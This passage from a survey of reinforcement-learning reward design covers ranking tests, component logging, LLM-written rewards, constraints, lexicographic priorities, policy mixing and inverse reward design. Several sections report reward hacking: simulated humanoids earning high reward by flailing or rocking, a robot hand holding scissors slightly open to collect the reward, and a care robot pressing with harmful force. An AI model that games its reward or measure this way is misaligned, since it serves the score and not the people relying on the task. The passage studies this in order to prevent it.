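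*Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong et al., 2026) applies a simpler version of this check to real robot data. People remotely steered a robot through three tasks, succeeding 25 times and failing 25 times in each. For each task, a good reward should give the success a higher average per step than the failure in all 625 possible pairs. Rewards that a language model wrote in one attempt did so for 62.5%, 47.9% and 51.3% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Rewards from the paper's method, which tells the language model which components have a causal effect on success, did so for 94.5% to 99.6% of pairs.

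Averaging reward per step hides incentives that depend on episode length. A robot that docks after ten careful steps earns about 10 per step, including the bonus, while one that waits beside the dock earns 0.975 per step. The original docking reward would therefore pass this test even at γ = 0.995, where waiting forever has the higher return.

### Watching the components during training

Ranking can only test a reward on behaviour that somebody has recorded or imagined. Muslimani and colleagues advise using varied trajectories, for instance from agents partly trained on different rewards, but an agent may still find behaviour that the set doesn't include. The designer therefore needs a separate measure of the true objective during training.

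Knox and colleagues recommend reporting the true return and the shaped return side by side. Most of the eight driving papers with shaping judged their agents by measures other than return, and only three reported the return. This made it hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from a bad reward or from poor learning. A designer can separate these causes by comparing the misbehaving agent's return with that of a known good episode, such as a careful human drive. If the agent's return is higher, the reward is at fault; if it is lower, training failed to find the better behaviour.

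Logging each component separately often shows where the return comes from. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the total reward rose while accuracy fell, and the separate curves for format and length explained the discrepancy. But these logs show only the rewards the agent has already received, not what it expects from each action or which component is influencing its choices.

MacGlashan and colleagues have the value network make one prediction for each component. They train each prediction on its own component of the reward, and the policy still learns from their weighted sum. To measure a component's influence in a given state, they calculate how the policy would change its action to raise the predicted return, then repeat the calculation without that component. The size of the difference is the component's influence.

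A component can supply a large share of the return but have little influence because the agent receives it regardless of its actions, as with the docking robot's smoothness. A component can also have little influence because a stronger one outweighs it.

The method revealed the early avoidance of falling that Knox and colleagues' critics worry about. In an obstacle course for a simulated two-legged robot, the penalty for falling had the most influence early in training, while the predicted reward for moving forward was close to zero, and the agent had learned to stand still. MacGlashan and colleagues then raised the weight on the fall penalty from 0.01 to 1 during training. Over ten runs, the agents made significantly more forward progress early on, which supports the idea of raising a penalty gradually to its true value.

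Separate predictions also revealed a fault outside the reward. In Lunar Lander, the predicted landing reward stayed flat after touchdown, although it should have risen as the reward came closer. The simulator waits many steps before giving the reward, and the agent's input doesn't change during that wait. Adding a timer that starts when the craft stops moving improved the predictions.

Several predictions are harder to learn than one, and a simple version of the method did worse than the standard algorithm. After two technical changes, the method matched or slightly beat the standard algorithm on average over eight simulated tasks. The predictions describe only the current policy, so they cannot show how the agent would behave after retraining on new weights.

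### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers combine these observations with guesswork. All eight driving research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error.

Knox and colleagues object to designing a reward by trial and error because the reward defines the problem, so changing it to help one solution alters what the agent is supposed to do. Adjusting the reward to suit one algorithm also biases comparisons with others. And designers probably train for longer once they have settled on a reward, which gives the agent time to find behaviour that the short trials never reached. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for a separately defined shaping reward, or when watching an agent changes the designer's view of what the task should measure.

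*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes how rewards tuned by trial and error can be overfitted or specify the task wrongly. Much of its evidence comes from practitioners who designed rewards for a game called Hungry-Thirsty. They had trouble even though the reward has only four weights, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A common mistake was to rank the four states by how good each looked, forgetting that the agent maximises the sum of rewards over an episode.

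Weights that rank states sensibly can still give more reward to the wrong behaviour, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step when it is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.8 when it is only hungry, 0.5 when it is only thirsty and 0 when it is both. Food and water are in opposite corners, six moves apart. An agent that stays beside the water and drinks whenever it is thirsty earns about 0.72 per step and never eats. An agent that travels between the corners can eat for about ten steps before thirst returns, then needs 13 steps to fetch a drink and come back. It earns at most about 0.68 per step, even though it is the only one of the two that makes any progress on the true objective.

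The same reward can look good with one algorithm and bad with another. An agent that explores little might learn to travel between food and water, and its designer would see it eating and keep the weights. An algorithm that explores more thoroughly would find that staying beside the water earns more reward. Algorithms also differ in their discount factor, clipping and normalisation, so the same weights may produce a different trade-off between the reward components.

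To reduce this risk, Muslimani and colleagues judged the rewards in their 2025 study by training agents with three algorithms, 18 combinations of settings and ten random starts for each. This is practical on a 16-square grid, but few designers could train that many agents for a robot or a language model.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do the tuning. The best-known system, Eureka (Ma et al., 2024), gives a model the task description and the simulator's source code and asks for a batch of reward programs. It trains a policy on each, keeps the reward whose policy does best at the task, and sends the model a summary of how each component changed during training. The model revises the reward, and the cycle repeats.

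*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, illustrates one such cycle. A model wrote eight rewards for a simulated arm that had to press a button. After a million training steps, the policy trained on the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, and the one trained on the worst never succeeded. The paper introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs 14 published methods in a common framework, and compares six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks.

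Most of the generated rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted their coefficients. The researchers think this is why extra rounds brought diminishing returns. The search didn't bring the rewards closer to the benchmarks' hand-written ones, and that closeness did not predict how well a policy performed. The researchers tested 30 design choices for such systems, and only four clearly helped. All four were simple, such as summarising the feedback or keeping the policy from the point in training where its own reward was highest.

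Two of the researchers also watched video clips and rated whether each policy did the task and whether it moved naturally. For two tasks, walking and crawling with a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. To check that this was not just a result of how the policies were trained, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned comparable rewards.

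Two of the authors rated the clips, knowing the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip. That probably matters little with behaviour this odd. The policies exploited the benchmark's hand-written reward, which multiplies its terms for posture, speed and effort instead of adding them, so multiplication did not prevent exploitation here. The result also weakens the advice to keep a separate measure, since an agent can satisfy that measure without doing what people want.

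Watching videos has limits too. The rank correlation between human ratings of success and the benchmark score was 0.78 on simple arm tasks, but 0.36 for simulated patient care and 0.26 for the humanoid. Force is hard to see on video, and one robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Some of the systems use a model to judge the clips, and that model was least accurate on the best policies.

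Yang and colleagues examined the rewards that Eureka generated for 20 tasks with simulated robot hands. With 10.4% of these rewards, the agent earned a high reward while failing the task, and another 21.2% gave no useful learning signal. For a second system, the figures were 4.7% and 12.6%. In one case, the agent could collect the reward for opening a pair of scissors by holding them slightly open.

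These figures come from a paper that promotes a rival method, and they cover all generated rewards, including many that Eureka would discard. Eureka selects rewards by task success, so an exploited reward should rarely survive if the measure of success is sound. If the measure can be gamed, as with the humanoid, the search will favour rewards that lead the agent to game it.

### Limits instead of weights

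Potentials, gates and separate normalisation all still produce a single number to maximise. Constrained reinforcement learning instead maximises one return while keeping others within set limits. For example, an agent could be trained to dock as fast as possible while crashing in at most 1% of attempts.

Designers can state such a limit in units they understand. Enforcing the same 1% limit through the reward took a crash penalty of 9,900 when success earned 100 and staying put earned 0, and that penalty would have to change if staying put earned anything. Turning a secondary component into a constraint also stops the agent from collecting reward for it. If the docking robot's smoothness only has to average 0.8, the robot gains nothing by standing still beside the dock.

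Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses constraints to let designers specify behaviour directly. The constraints use indicator costs, which are 1 when an event happens and 0 when it does not. The average of such a cost is how often the event happens, so a designer can write the limit as a percentage.

The usual training method turns the limit back into a weight. It maximises

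main return + λ × (constrained return − required minimum)

and raises λ while the agent falls short of the minimum, then lowers it when there is room to spare. The software is now searching for the exchange rate, so it meets the same sudden flips that designers do.

In the mining example, the three sites yield (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Suppose the owner wants as much of the first mineral as possible but at least 3 of the second. The mixed site is the best single site that meets this requirement. But the site with only the first mineral scores highest when λ is below 1, and the site with only the second scores highest when λ is above 1, so the method alternates between them and never picks the mixed site. It can meet the requirement on average by spending 70% of the time at the first site and 30% at the second, but this doesn't work if every day's delivery has to contain both minerals.

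Swings like these may be one reason *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes constrained methods as often unstable and hard to optimise. A limit on an average also allows occasional disasters, and estimating a 1% crash rate takes an agent as many attempts for a constraint as for a penalty. If no policy can meet the limits, λ keeps growing until the constraint overwhelms the main goal.

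### Strict priorities

A designer may think that no amount of smoothness should make up for a crash. Lexicographic methods handle this by ranking the components. They compare policies on the most important component and use the next only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second.

Taken literally, this rule ranks a parked car above any car that drives, because every journey carries some risk. This is the opposite of the error in the seven driving rewards that favoured a crash. The lower components would also almost never count, because measurements with many decimal places rarely tie exactly.

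The usual fix is to set a threshold. A crash risk of 0.1% or less might count as safe enough, and the agent then chooses among the qualifying policies by the next component. This resembles a constraint, except that when no policy qualifies, the agent gets as close to the threshold as possible. Above the threshold, no gain in comfort can make up for a higher crash risk.

However, the threshold lets a tiny difference in risk outweigh everything else. A policy with a risk of 0.11% that does everything else very well ranks below one with a risk of 0.10% that barely does the job, even if the difference in risk is smaller than the measurement error. The designer must also apply the threshold to whole episodes, because an agent that accepts a new 0.1% risk of crashing at each of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of crashing at some point in the episode.

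A weighted sum can work like strict priority when the main component takes only a few separate values, as in the method that adjusts a language model's reward by at most 0.05. When the main component is continuous, a large gain on other components can always outweigh a small enough loss on the main one.

### A separate policy for each reward

Liang and colleagues train one policy for each reward and combine the policies instead of the rewards. Their method, PRISM, also trains a "negative" policy to produce answers that fail on at least one reward. All the policies share one language model and differ in a short learned prefix added to the input.

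A language model gives every possible next word fragment a score, called a logit, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. PRISM combines the scores as

α₁ × (first policy) + … + αₙ × (nth policy) − γ × (negative policy)

Here γ is the strength of the negative policy, not a discount factor, and the α values add up to 1 + γ. The experiments with three rewards used α values such as 0.55, 0.25 and 0.25, with γ at 0.05. Because the rule multiplies probabilities, a fragment is unlikely to appear if one policy gives it a probability near zero, whatever probabilities the others give it.

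The designer can change the α values after training, unlike the weights in a fixed weighted sum. In a tool-calling test with rewards for correctness, format and length, giving any one policy the largest α produced the best result on that policy's measure.

The main comparison used science questions and rewarded correctness and format. The table gives an overall score out of 100, which averages accuracy, the share of answers in the correct format, and the share that are both correct and correctly formatted. The baseline is the best of GRPO with summed rewards, GRPO with multiplied rewards, and GDPO.

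| Model | Best baseline | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 45.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 63.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Liang and colleagues print 71.3 for PRISM in the second row, but the separate scores they report for that model average 65.9. With that correction, only the first model shows a large gain, and most of it comes from formatting. On the harder question set, correct formatting rose from 28% with the best baseline to 81% with PRISM, while accuracy rose from 31% to 33%.

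The derivation also undercuts the slogan in the paper's title. In theory, the combined policy maximises a weighted sum of the rewards, minus a penalty for failing on any of them and another for moving far from the original model. Mixing policies therefore still involves exchange rates between rewards, now set by the α values. It may make learning easier, because an easy reward no longer competes with a hard one inside the same update. It also takes more computation, since every fragment needs one calculation per policy. Three rewards take about four times the memory and arithmetic of a single policy, although running the calculations in parallel avoids most of the delay.

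### Doubt about what the designer meant

All of these methods treat the designer's formula, limits or ranking as correct. Inverse reward design instead treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and infers which other rewards they might have meant. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that worked well in the situations they had in mind, so the reward provides little evidence of what they want in situations they never considered.

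Suppose the designer of the docking robot tested it only on dry floors, and the warehouse has a wet patch on the direct route. The reward formula has no component for wet floors, which could mean that they don't matter or that nobody thought of them. The direct route takes ten steps and the detour twenty. Counting only the bonus of 100 at γ = 0.99, the direct route is worth 90.4 and the detour 81.8, so a robot that maximises this reward drives through the water. If the robot assigns a 10% probability to a version of the reward with a penalty of 200 for a wet floor, the direct route loses about 20 in expectation and the detour has the higher value.

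This protects against missing components, which reweighting or limiting the existing ones can't do. But someone has to supply the alternative rewards and their probabilities, and the robot can't guard against a reward that isn't on the list. If it plans for the worst version of the reward instead of the average one, a long list may leave it with no acceptable action. The early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues has the same weakness in a simpler form, because the designer has to choose the angle it guards against.
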